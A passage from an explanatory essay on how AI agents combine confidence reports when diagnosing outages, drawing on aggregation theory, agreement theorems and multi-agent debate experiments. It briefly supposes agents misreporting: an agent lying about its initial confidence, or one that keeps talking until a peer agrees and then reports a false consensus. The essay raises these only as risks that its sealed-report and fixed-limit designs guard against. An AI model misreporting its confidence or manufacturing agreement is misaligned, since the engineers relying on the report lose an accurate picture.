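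More labels won't bring them together. Starting with one chance in a million instead of 1% wouldn't have helped either, because that number appears in both the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancels out.

The agents in this example disagree because they saw a stream of labels that both had thought very unlikely, and they had different views about what it would mean. Small uncertainty does not always have this effect, and Acemoglu and colleagues work out when it does, under a technical assumption called uniform convergence. An operator can often prevent the problem by showing both agents the labels from past outages whose causes engineers have confirmed. The agents then learn what the labels mean separately from working out what caused this outage.

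### Which way to err

If A can't judge B exactly, it may be better to underrate B slightly than to overrate it. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) studies agents who act in sequence and underestimate the quality of their peers' private information. According to the summary in *Learning about informativeness* (2024), mildly condescending agents may do better than accurate ones, in that the expected number who act wrongly is finite.

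Agents that trust their own evidence more also reveal more of it. If an agent always follows the crowd, later agents learn nothing from its choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey, draws the same conclusion from models of overconfidence.

The benefit goes mostly to later agents, so this advice suits an operator running a long chain of agents better than a lone agent making a single decision. People may not need it, since Weizsäcker found in a meta-analysis of 13 experiments that they already give others' choices too little weight. Language models may need it more, given how strongly Gemma reacted to opposing advice when its own first answer was hidden.

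### Guarding against the worst case

A might have no basis for putting probabilities on B's possible rules. For such cases, researchers who study *robust aggregation* look for the formula with the lowest *regret* in the worst case. A formula's regret is its expected squared error minus that of someone who sees all the agents' evidence and knows how it bears on the claim.

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017), by Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, first shows that if the agents' evidence could be related in any way, no formula can guarantee less regret than ignoring both reports and answering 0.5. The regret from answering 0.5 is at most 1/4.

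Their proof uses a case that also works for the software change. Suppose the change causes an outage if and only if two servers run different versions, and each server is equally likely to have the old version or the new one. A knows the version on one server and B knows the version on the other. Neither version alone is evidence about the outage, so both agents always report 0.5. Their combined information determines whether there will be an outage, but no formula can recover the answer from two reports of 0.5. If A and B had exchanged version numbers instead, both would have known the answer.

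Robust formulas become useful once A can rule out such cases. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky found that a formula can guarantee surprisingly low regret for some natural families of evidence, such as when the agents' evidence is independent given the truth, or when one agent knows everything the other does and possibly more. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to compute nearly optimal formulas when there is a finite list of possibilities. Earlier work had relied on guesswork and tuning.

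The three rules A is considering for B are a short list of this kind, and A can do the calculation by hand for a single report. If the right credence is c and A states r, the regret is (r − c)². The right credence could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, so A minimizes its worst-case regret by stating the midpoint, 0.80, which keeps the regret to at most about 0.01. The equally weighted average, 0.82, has a regret of 0.014 if B multiplied.

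With these particular numbers, the most cautious approach leaves A's confidence unchanged. Two of the three rules imply that A should become more confident, but a worst-case approach disregards them to guard against the third. If A has any record of how B behaves, weighting the rules will usually work better.

A also needs to know the prior. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) studies formulas that work without it and finds that the guaranteed regret can't be lower than when the prior is known. With no restrictions on the evidence, the best guarantee is again 1/4. If a company records how often its software changes cause outages, its agents can use that rate as the prior.

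### When agents disagree about the rule itself

A and B might know each other's rules and disagree about which is correct. Suppose both have read the same logs, but A thinks agents should average their estimates and B thinks each should keep its own. A's rule gives 0.75 and B's gives 0.80. If A also regards B as a peer on which rule is correct, then under conciliatory updating it seems A should become less sure of conciliatory updating itself.

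If A is certain of averaging and B is certain of staying put, then averaging their views on the rule leaves A with 0.5 confidence in averaging. A's credence about the outage becomes 0.775. Each time B repeats its view and A averages again, A's confidence in averaging halves, to 0.25 and then 0.125. A therefore grows more confident in staying put, and its credence about the outage moves back toward 0.8.

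Part of this slide comes from double counting, because B's second statement of the same opinion is not new evidence. But the first step involves no double counting, and that step alone raises the objection that conciliation undermines itself.

Elga answered this charge in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) by changing his view. He compares an update rule to a consumer magazine that rates both appliances and other consumer magazines. If it tells readers to buy one toaster but also to trust a rival magazine that recommends another, they can't follow all of its advice. A magazine therefore has to rank itself first to give consistent advice. Elga thinks the same is true of any fundamental rule for forming beliefs. A can conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement, and this exception isn't special pleading, because every competing rule needs one too.

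The argument shows that a rule must exempt itself to be consistent, but not that the rule is correct. A steadfast agent can claim the same exemption for its rule of not changing its confidence when others disagree.

Christensen accepts more of the charge in *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013), granting that someone who holds the conciliatory view should become less confident of it when able philosophers reject it. But this doesn't make the view false, since people can have good reasons to doubt something true. He thinks an agent in this position must fall short of some ideal of rationality whatever it does.

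In *Resolute Conciliationism* (2015), John Pittard argues that A has no impartial option in this dispute. If A lowers its confidence in conciliation because B disagrees, it still relies on conciliatory reasoning, which B rejects. A can defer to B's opinion or to B's way of reasoning, but it can't consistently do both. A can therefore stay firm about conciliation and still take B seriously.

Justin replies to a more recent version of the charge by the philosopher Jonathan Dixon. Dixon argues that conciliation tells peers to suspend belief when they disagree, and peers disagree about conciliation, so they should suspend belief in it. Dixon adds that any defense of the view will almost certainly rely on a premise that some peers dispute, so the same argument defeats the defense.

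Justin answers that this works against a rule about suspending belief but not against every rule about degrees of confidence. Suppose eight philosophers have 0.85 confidence in conciliation and two have 0.10. Averaging leaves them all at 0.70, so they are still fairly confident. This reply is weak because it depends on how many philosophers favor conciliation. Justin himself writes that the conciliatory view has had a largely negative reception, and if two philosophers had 0.85 confidence and eight had 0.10, the average would be 0.25.

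The dispute about rules also affects how strongly agreement counts as evidence. De Langhe (2013), in *Peer disagreement under multiple epistemic systems*, points out that peers who share the evidence about a question may not share the evidence for their methods of assessing it. He simulated groups whose members used more than one method and found that consensus was a weaker sign of the truth and that splitting the difference was no longer the best strategy.

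Unlike the philosophers, designers of AI agents can test both rules on past outages with confirmed causes and keep the one with the lower squared error. During an exchange, it makes sense for A to follow Elga and keep its rule fixed. B's opinion that A should average less is weak evidence compared with several hundred scored cases, and B may have its own reasons for giving the advice.

### Collect initial confidence before anyone speaks

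The simplest way to deal with an unknown update rule is to get B's figure before B hears any other agent's opinion. In the example at the start of this section, B would have reported 0.70, 0.60 or 0.37 if A had kept quiet. A would then have known whether to move to 0.90, 0.86 or 0.70 without needing to know B's rule.

A coordinating program can do this with *sealed* reports:

1. It asks each agent for its confidence and a short list of the evidence it used.
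2. It stores the answers where no other agent can read them.
3. It releases them all at once, after the last one arrives.
4. It keeps the initial figures attached to the case, so that later reports don't replace them.

The program also has to prevent the agents from learning each other's confidence indirectly. If A writes "almost certainly the software change" in a shared incident log before B answers, B's report is no longer independent of A's, even though B hasn't seen a number.

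Agents with different owners may not trust a single coordinator. Instead, each can first publish a cryptographic hash of its confidence figure combined with a long random string. The hash fixes the figure without revealing it. Once every agent has published a hash, they all disclose their figures and strings, and anyone can check that these match the hashes. This stops B from adjusting its figure after seeing A's, but B can still lie about its confidence from the start.

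Economic research on crowds offers support for sealing reports. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes Banerjee's 1992 point that a group can learn more efficiently if some of its early members don't observe the others. Those members have to use their own evidence, so later members can learn from it. Sealed reports put every agent in that position for one round.

### Send the evidence and its origin with the number

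Agents that have already talked to others can't give a sealed report, but they can say where their confidence came from. A useful message from B would include:

- its initial confidence and its current confidence
- each piece of evidence it used, with an identifier such as a query number or log line
- which agent first found each piece
- whose opinions it had heard before reporting

If the identifiers show that B and a third agent, C, both relied on the same database query, A can count that query once instead of twice. The survey of information cascades calls such double counting *persuasion bias* or *correlation neglect*.

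Identifiers also let A go back to the original message, which matters more the more times a message has been relayed. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies receivers who get information only through chains of others who relay it with errors. A receiver that knows the error rates exactly can learn the truth by collecting enough separate chains, but one that is even slightly unsure of them learns nothing from long chains, no matter how many it collects.

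Suppose each relay turns a "yes" into a "no" 5% of the time, and a "no" into a "yes" equally often. After 50 relays, 50.3% of chains deliver "yes" if the original message was "yes", compared with 49.7% if it was "no". With enough chains, A could detect that difference. But if relays turn "no" into "yes" 6% of the time, the figures become 54.7% and 54.4%. A one-point uncertainty about that error rate therefore affects the expected share of "yes" far more than the original message does.

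Short chains preserve the original answer much more reliably. After five relays, an original "yes" arrives as "yes" about 80% of the time under either error rate, and an original "no" arrives as "yes" between 20% and 24% of the time. If the message lets A look up the original log line, the chain's length doesn't matter.

### Estimate the rule from past exchanges

Sealed reports also reveal B's rule over time. For each past exchange, A needs B's sealed figure, the opinion B then heard, and B's revised figure. A doesn't need to know what caused the outage, so it can use every exchange, including those about cases that nobody ever solved. If A has access to B, it can also run the test with an invented adviser.

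Suppose B once started at 0.6, heard 0.8 and revised to 0.72. B would have stayed at 0.6 if it ignored others, moved to 0.70 if it averaged, and moved to 0.86 if it multiplied the odds. If B's figures typically differ from its rule's result by about 0.1, and A began by giving the three rules equal weight, this exchange raises A's probability that B averages to 53%. Five exchanges with the same result would raise it to 96%. A would then take B's 0.7 to mean that B started at 0.6, and would settle close to 0.86.

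A learns most about B's rule when B's sealed figure differs noticeably from the opinion it then hears. If B had started at 0.8 and heard 0.8, it would have stayed at 0.8 whether it ignored A or averaged the two figures.

After a few dozen exchanges, A can fit weights using the equation from the invented-adviser test instead of choosing from the list of named rules. Fitted weights can describe an agent that gives others half the weight it gives itself, which matches none of the three rules. If A keeps the list, it should leave some probability for rules that aren't on it.

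An estimate of B's rule from past exchanges describes how B responded to the agents in those exchanges, and it might not hold for A. For example, B may defer to a well-known company's agent but ignore A. If A has never dealt with B and can't get a sealed report, it can ask B for its evidence or reread the logs itself, since neither requires guessing B's rule.

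## Running several rounds and knowing when to stop

After B reports 0.7, A can revise its own figure and send it to B, B can respond, and so on. Whether another round helps depends on what information each new figure adds to the earlier ones.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) rules out disagreement between Bayesian agents with a common prior only when their updated probabilities are common knowledge. This means that A must know B's figure, B must know that A knows it, A must know that B knows that, and so on without end. When B first reports 0.7, A has not yet responded, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.7 doesn't contradict the theorem.

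*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two agents can reach agreement by taking turns stating their current probabilities, with each updating on what it hears. If they share a prior and each has only finitely many possible pieces of evidence, they agree after finitely many steps.

### An exchange in which A never changes its number

Suppose A and B both know the company's record of 40 past outages. A has read the server log, which shows either timeouts or memory errors. B has read the deployment history, which shows whether the latest change touched the page layout or the database. The table gives the share of past outages caused by a software change.

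| | Layout change | Database change |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Memory errors | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

This time the log shows timeouts and the change touched the layout. The agents exchange only probabilities:

1. A says 0.8, because software changes caused 16 of the 20 outages with timeouts. A would have said the same after seeing memory errors, so B learns nothing.
2. B says 0.7, because changes caused 14 of the 20 outages that followed a layout change. After a database change, B would have said 0.9, so A now knows what B saw.
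3. A says 0.8 again, because the rate for timeouts and a layout change is 8 in 10. This time A would have said 0.6 if the log had shown memory errors, so B now knows what A saw.
4. B says 0.8.

A used B's report fully, though repeating 0.8 makes it look stubborn in this transcript. B also learned something from the second 0.8 that it did not learn from the first. If the log had shown memory errors, the figures would have been 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and the agents would have agreed on a number below both of their opening ones. In both cases, each agent works out what the other must have seen to report its figure, rather than compromising.

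Agents can keep disagreeing for much longer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of steps, two agents can repeat the same conflicting figures until the last step, when they agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which the agents say 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25, and then both settle on 0.75. Each repetition rules out some evidence that would have made the speaker sure of the answer, because the speaker would then have said 0 or 1.

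Matching numbers don't show that an exchange is over, either. In another of their examples, each agent says 0.25 twice, and then both jump to 0.75. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong has a simpler case. A coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and it lands on the favored side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Two people each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 0.9 confident that the coin favors heads. When the first says so, the second should move to 0.94, because they may have seen different flips. If they also said which flip they saw, both would end at 0.9 if it was the same one and 0.99 if it wasn't.

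In the 2023 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that any finite sequence of figures could be the start of a rational exchange, as long as neither agent disagrees after the other has claimed certainty. B could go from 0.2 to 0.9 and back, and an auditor who read only the conversation could not conclude that it had reasoned badly. The auditor has to compare the figures with what actually caused the outages.

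### How many messages agreement takes

An exchange that ends eventually might still be too long to use. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, found an upper limit. Two agents with a common prior who take turns stating their probabilities will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 / (δ × ε²)

messages. For agreement within 0.1 in 90% of cases, that is 1,000 messages. For agreement within 0.25 in 75% of cases, it is 64. The limit is the same whether the agents have read ten lines of evidence or ten million.

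The proof tracks the square of the latest speaker's credence, averaged over every situation the prior allows. In the outage table, A's first figure is 0.8 in all four cells, so the average square is 0.64. B's reply is 0.7 in half the cases and 0.9 in the other half, which gives 0.65. A's second figure is 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 or 1.0 depending on the cell, which gives 0.66. Each message raises the average by the mean squared difference between the new figure and the previous one, here 0.1², or 0.01. While the agents still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message must therefore add more than δ × ε². Because the average cannot exceed 1, disagreement this large and this likely cannot continue indefinitely.

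This is a worst-case limit, and the outage example needed only four messages. But Aaronson constructed cases in which stating probabilities back and forth takes almost 1/ε² messages. In those cases, a different protocol needs only one short message from each agent. For N agents in a network where a message takes at most d steps to get from any agent to any other, the limit is on the order of N × d² / (δ × ε²).

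Aaronson's analysis also gives a test that few real conversations would pass. After A tells B its figure, A should expect B's reply to equal that figure on average. In the outage example, A says 0.8 and B is equally likely to say 0.7 or 0.9. If A's log of past exchanges shows that B's replies to 0.8 average 0.6, the two agents are not updating as Bayesians with a common prior.

Aaronson calculates the probability of success from the agents' shared prior, so the guarantee means little if that prior is badly wrong. Most agents also can't do the necessary calculations. Aaronson found a way to imitate ideal Bayesians with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls it impractical.

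*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) obtains a similar limit without a common prior. It replaces the prior with *conversation calibration*, a condition that a designer can check against outcomes. For B to meet it, the claim must prove true on 70% of the days when A said 0.8 and B then replied 0.7, and B's figure must match the outcomes in the same way for every other pair of figures and in every round. Ordinary calibration considers only B's number, not the number B was answering.

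If both agents meet the condition over a long enough series of cases, they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds in all but a share δ of those cases. Their final figures also have a lower squared error than either agent's opening figures, and longer conversations bring larger gains. Collina and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that turns any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whichever agent it talks to. A designer could place this algorithm between a language model and its partner, much like the recalibration step described earlier. The algorithm needs cases with confirmed outcomes, and the partner has to meet the condition too.

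Agents can also exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. They agree when each rates the other's recommendation within ε of its own on a usefulness scale from 0 to 1. The limit is then 1/(δε) rounds, which is 100 when δ and ε are both 0.1. If A and B both recommend undoing the software change, the difference between their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 no longer matters to the engineer.

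The method also works for larger groups, without requiring every agent to track every other. One agent can act as a hub that meets the calibration condition with each of the others, and the others need to meet it only with the hub.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Agents can agree from the start and still miss the answer. In the earlier example, an outage depended on whether two servers ran different versions, and each agent knew the version of only one server. Both agents could repeat 0.5 forever without learning anything.

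Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis called such cases rare, which is true for ideal agents. Suppose each server has a 51% chance of running the old version. An agent that sees the old version now says 0.49, and one that sees the new version says 0.51. The first report reveals which version the first agent saw, so the second agent then knows the answer for certain. But if the agents round to one decimal place, both still say 0.5. Language models that report confidence in tenths would lose this information, and even with more precise reports, they would need to know how to interpret them.

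*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) identifies a condition under which ideal agents who nearly agree must be close to the answer they would reach by pooling all their evidence. The agents' evidence must be *substitutes*, meaning that A's evidence is worth less to someone who already has B's. If both read the same log, A's copy is worth nothing to B, so the condition holds. It fails badly with the two servers, where learning one version reduces the expected squared error by 0.25 for someone who knows the other version and by nothing for someone who doesn't. The condition must also keep holding as the conversation narrows down what each agent might have seen.

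This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the outage table, the log is useless on its own and useful only alongside the deployment history, yet A and B still reached the figure that pooling would have given them.

*Collaborative Prediction*, a follow-up by Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), gives a condition that suits trained models better. Whenever some model with access to both agents' data can beat a constant guess, a model with access to only A's data or only B's must also be able to beat it, if only slightly. If this condition holds, the agents can become as accurate by exchanging predictions as the best joint model of that kind. Models that add up weighted pieces of evidence meet the condition, so once ideal Bayesians agree, they are at least as accurate as the best such weighted sum, whatever the prior.

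The guarantee also holds for the two servers, but it doesn't help there, because no weighted sum of the two versions predicts an outage better than always answering 0.5. Exchanging numbers works well when each piece of evidence is informative on its own, but agents have to exchange the evidence itself when the answer depends on how the pieces fit together, as it often does in debugging.

### Repeated averaging

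Many systems use a much simpler procedure, in which each agent replaces its figure with a weighted average of everyone's figures and then does so again. The statistician Morris DeGroot analyzed this process in 1974. If x(t) is the list of the agents' figures in round t, and W is a table in which each row holds one agent's weights and adds up to 1, the rule is

x(t + 1) = W × x(t).

Suppose A starts at 0.8, B at 0.7 and a third agent, C, at 0.3. A and C each talk only to B, and B talks to both.

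| Listener | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After one round, A is at 0.75, B at 0.625 and C at 0.50. After two rounds, they are at 0.69, 0.625 and 0.56, and they eventually converge on 0.625.

That result gives B's opening figure a weight of one half and the others a quarter each. B counts double because both of the other agents listen to it, even though its evidence is no better than theirs. If the three agents had independent evidence and started from even odds, the right answer would be 0.80, because B's 0.7 and C's 0.3 cancel out and leave only A's evidence.

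The economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel called the underlying mistake *persuasion bias*. Agents who keep averaging treat each round's figures as new information, but after the first round those figures mostly repeat what has already gone around the group. In the second round, a quarter of the figure A gets from B comes from A's own 0.8. An agent's influence on the outcome then depends on its position in the network as well as the quality of its evidence. An agent that never changes its figure would eventually pull all the others to that figure.

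Repeated averaging stays within the range of the opening figures, but repeated multiplication can go well beyond it. If A and B multiply their odds once, both correctly move to 0.90, assuming independent evidence and an even prior. If they then treat each other's 0.90 as new evidence and multiply again, they reach 0.99, and a third round takes them above 0.999, even though they have collected no new evidence since the first report.

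An agent can avoid both errors by asking what each new figure adds to the earlier ones. If A can predict B's next report exactly from the earlier ones, that report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and A should ignore it. When agents can't do this calculation, they should combine their initial figures only once.

### What experiments on debate have found

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether debate helps language models more than a vote alone. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense questions, and judgments about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. In the main form of debate, every agent saw all the answers from the previous round, and a vote at the end decided the group's answer. For comparison, they took a vote on the agents' first answers, with no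 debate.

| Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.7205 | 0.6203 |
| Debate, two rounds | 0.7377 | 0.6929 |
| Debate, three rounds | 0.7112 | 0.6788 |
| Debate, five rounds | 0.7050 | 0.6761 |
| Vote without debate | 0.7691 | 0.7242 |

Two rounds of debate beat a single agent, but a vote did better than any amount of debate and used less compute. With Qwen, the group did slightly worse after five rounds of debate than one agent alone.

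Qwen's average combines very different results across tasks. On arithmetic, voting scored 0.99, while debate fell from 0.76 after two rounds to 0.67 after five. On school mathematics, voting scored 0.94 and two rounds of debate scored 0.89. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate did about as well as voting or slightly better, averaging 0.703 against 0.691. Llama's results were less mixed, and voting beat two rounds of debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

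Letting one agent read all the answers and write the group's reply was much worse. With Qwen, it averaged 0.655 after two rounds, below a single agent working alone, and scored 0.43 on arithmetic. The agent writing the reply apparently replaced mostly correct answers with its own mistakes.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each agent has an urn of balls representing possible answers. An agent answers by drawing a ball, and after each round it adds one matching ball for each answer it heard and one for its own. Suppose each of five agents starts with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly. On average, three of the five answers will be right. An agent that adds three right balls and two wrong ones then has six right balls out of ten, so its chance of answering correctly is still 0.6.

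A particular debate may move toward or away from the truth, but the expected belief in the right answer never changes. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. The proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it listens to, which holds for identical agents that all hear one another. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy before any vote also barely changed between rounds.

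In the urn model, debating before a vote can also make the vote less accurate. With five independent agents, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time, because all five have added the same balls and tend to make the same mistakes.

But the result depends on these agents counting answers without treating them as evidence of what is true. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a Bayesian knows that each agent is independently right 60% of the time. If four agents out of five choose the same answer, the odds in its favor are 1.5³, or 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.77. An urn agent that started undecided between the same two answers might add four balls to one side and one to the other, without accounting for how reliable each answer is.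 Averaged over all the ways five agents could split, a Bayesian who adopts the more likely answer will be right 68.3% of the time, up from 60%. More generally, a Bayesian with a correct model of the other agents expects to become more accurate by listening to them.

In this example, the Bayesian always chooses the majority answer. If all five agents were Bayesians who heard every first answer, each would adopt the majority answer after one round, and a second round would give them no new information. The theorem is therefore an argument against debate between agents that merely copy one another in proportion. It does not rule out gains when agents weigh answers properly or find errors in each other's reasoning, as one agent did in the treasure-chest example.

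Choi and colleagues tried to make debate favor correct answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, these changes raised Qwen's average from about 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.76, still below the 0.77 from voting alone. When the program used the answer key to lock in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, the average rose to 0.83. Agents often produce the right answer during a debate, but it is hard to recognize.

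### Adding trained confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to help agents recognize right answers by training them to state their confidence and respond to other agents' confidence. Each agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, and rewarded agents for being right and for giving high scores only when they were right.

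They used the same two models, with five agents and five rounds. The results for Qwen on the full MMLU benchmark, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.735 |
| Ordinary debate | 0.727 |
| Vote without debate | 0.764 |
| Debate with more varied first answers | 0.743 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 0.769 |

Debate with trained confidence scored about four points higher than debate without it, but only half a point higher than voting. Its margin over voting was larger on some other benchmarks. On difficult science questions that the models had not trained on, debate with confidence scored 0.350 and voting scored 0.335.

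Even these margins may overstate the method's benefit. Five agents debating over five rounds produce 25 answers, while the vote used only five, and Choi and colleagues proved that voting improves with more voters when the right answer is the model's most common one. The debaters also received extra training, partly on questions of the same kind as the test. Zhu and colleagues controlled for this to some extent by training other agents to pick the best answer without rewarding them for calibrated confidence. When both groups started from varied first answers, the agents trained without that reward scored 0.752 on MMLU, and those trained with it scored 0.769. A stronger test would compare the debate with a vote among the trained agents that uses the same number of answers.

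To get more varied first answers, the program drew ten and kept the five that differed most. With this selection, at least one Qwen agent started with the right answer on 91% of questions, up from 79%. But on MMLU, debate starting from these answers did worse than an ordinary vote. Choosing answers because they differ makes rare answers look more common than they are, so the number of agents giving an answer becomes a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

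Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the urn model, the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents add more balls for confident answers and confident answers are more often right. Suppose an agent has three right balls and two wrong ones, and hears three right answers with a weight of 0.8 each and two wrong answers with a weight of 0.6 each. Its belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.63. If the weights are swapped, it falls to 0.57. The theorem assumes that confidence tracks correctness, so a designer has to establish that this holds for their agents, in later rounds as well as the first.

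The two experiments leave a lot untested. Their main results come from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models released in 2024. Choi and colleagues also tried a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen on two benchmarks, where voting and two-round debate scored within a percentage point of each other. Much stronger models might be better at spotting mistakes in another agent's argument, or they might make fewer mistakes that an argument could fix.

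The tasks matter at least as much. Every agent saw the whole question, so none had evidence that the others lacked, and voting without discussion lost no information. When agents hold different evidence, a vote can reject the more likely answer. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.2, A and B each gave the software change a probability of 0.4 based on independent evidence. Both would vote against it, even though their combined evidence makes it 0.64 likely. These experiments are therefore good evidence against long debates about shared exam questions, but weak evidence about agents that have each investigated a different part of a system.

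### When to stop

For A and B, a workable procedure is:

1. Collect sealed initial figures, with a list of the evidence behind each.
2. If the agents read the same evidence, combine their figures or take a vote, and stop.
3. If they read different evidence, have them exchange it once and let each agent form a new estimate.
4. Run another round only if the last one produced new evidence or a specific error to check, and the result could change the decision.
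5. Stop in any case after a fixed number of rounds, chosen in advance.

The fourth step is easiest to see in the outage table. After B says 0.7, it knows that A's next figure will be 0.8 or 0.6, with equal probability. If the engineer will undo the change at 0.75 or above, A's reply determines whether that happens, so it is worth waiting for. If the engineer will undo it at anything above 0.5, either reply leads to the change being undone, so the agents can stop.

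Agreement is a poor signal to stop, because agents can agree by coincidence or by copying each other. Aaronson points out that for any number of steps, there may be cases in which two agents nearly agree until the last step and then disagree sharply. A program that stops as soon as two figures match will sometimes stop just before the exchange becomes useful. A better test is whether either agent still has evidence the other hasn't seen. Rising confidence is also a poor signal, because confidence rises in failed debates too.

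In Choi and colleagues' experiments, both models did best after two rounds, the fewest tested, and did worse after three and worse still after five, whether each agent saw all the others' answers or only some of them. A company with different models and tasks can find its own limit by replaying old outages with confirmed causes and scoring the group's answer after each round. Only cases where the answer changed matter for the comparison. If a third round corrects 22 answers and spoils 18, the difference could easily be chance. If it corrects 27 and spoils 13, the round is probably worth running.

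The limit has to be fixed before the conversation starts. If A can stop at any point, it can keep talking until B happens to agree and then report a consensus. If the agents still differ at the limit, the program shouldn't push them to a common figure. It can combine their initial figures, add any evidence that came up later, and show the engineer what they still disagree about.

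## Choosing whether to stay, reconsider or switch

A and B may still disagree after exchanging all their evidence. Suppose A concludes that the software change caused the outage and B concludes that it didn't. A can keep its answer, examine the evidence again or adopt B's answer. The best choice depends partly on what B does, which makes this a problem for game theory.

Heesen and van der Kolk model it as a game between two detectives who examine the same crime scene and disagree about whether the butler is guilty. For A and B, the game works like this:

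1. A examines the evidence and reaches the true answer with probability p. B does the same with probability q. Both agents know p and q from their track records.
2. If the answers match, the game ends.
3. If they don't, each agent follows one of three strategies. It can *stay* with its answer, *reconsider* by examining the evidence afresh, or *switch* to the answer the other agent just gave.
4. The agents repeat the third step, without changing strategies, until they agree.

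Heesen and van der Kolk call the second strategy Suspend, but the agent suspends judgment only until it has looked again. An agent scores 1 if it ends with a true belief and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is its chance of ending up right.

The game allows only yes-or-no answers. If A is at 0.8 and B is at 0.7, both blame the software change, so they would count as agreeing. The numbers p and q measure how often each agent is right in general, not how confident it is about this outage.

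The table gives each agent's chance of ending with a true belief. Where there is one formula, it applies to both.

| | B stays | B reconsiders | B switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | p for A, q for B | p | p |
| A reconsiders | q | pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) | p(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) / (1 − p(1 − p)) |
| A switches | q | q(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) / (1 − q(1 − q)) | pq |

If only one agent stays, the other eventually arrives at the same answer, so the final answer is right only if the staying agent was right at the start. If both reconsider, they keep giving new answers until they agree. In each round, both are right with probability pq and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives the formula in the center. If A reconsiders while B switches, B always holds A's previous answer, so after an initial disagreement the game ends when A gives the same answer twice in a row.

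In the bottom right cell, both agents switch after disagreeing, so they swap answers forever. The published value, pq, includes only the cases in which both started with the truth, so endless swapping is scored as a failure. But when both agents stay and disagree forever, each agent is still scored for being right. If swapping were scored the same way, each agent would be right in half the rounds after a disagreement, and the value would be (p + q) / 2. This wouldn't change which strategies are best for agents that are right more than half the time.

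### Two equally reliable agents

If both agents are right 80% of the time, the table becomes:

| | B stays | B reconsiders | B switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A reconsiders | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| A switches | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own. Both agents staying is an equilibrium, because if B stays, A gets 0.80 whatever it does. Both agents reconsidering is the only other equilibrium. A gets 0.94 there, and would get 0.80 by staying or 0.91 by switching.

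The 0.94 comes from multiplying the odds for two independent reports of 0.8. The agents initially disagree on 32% of questions, and then need about one and a half more rounds on average before their answers match, so reconsidering adds little work in this model.

Heesen and van der Kolk find that steadfast and conciliatory updating can both be rational when two agents are equally good and better than chance. Philosophers have argued about this case most, and they usually present the two approaches as rivals, only one of which can be rational. Heesen and van der Kolk concede that their result favors the steadfast view if that view claims only that an agent *may* keep its belief, but they prefer reconsidering as advice on what to do.

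One argument for reconsidering is that both agents end up right more often, so two agents that could discuss their strategies beforehand would choose it. Reconsidering is also *weakly dominant*, meaning it does at least as well as the alternatives whatever B does, and better in some cases. It is therefore the safe choice when A doesn't know B's strategy. A loses nothing if B is stubborn, and gains 11 to 14 points over staying if B does anything else.

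They also point out that reconsidering tolerates errors in the track records. Both agents staying is an equilibrium only if p and q are exactly equal, which A could never establish from a finite record. If A is right 80% of the time, both agents reconsidering is an equilibrium for any q from 0.67 to 0.94.

### When one agent is more reliable

Now suppose A is right 90% of the time and B is right 60% of the time.

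| | B stays | B reconsiders | B switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | 0.90 for A, 0.60 for B | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| A reconsiders | 0.60 | 0.931 | 0.949 |
| A switches | 0.60 | 0.758 | 0.540 |

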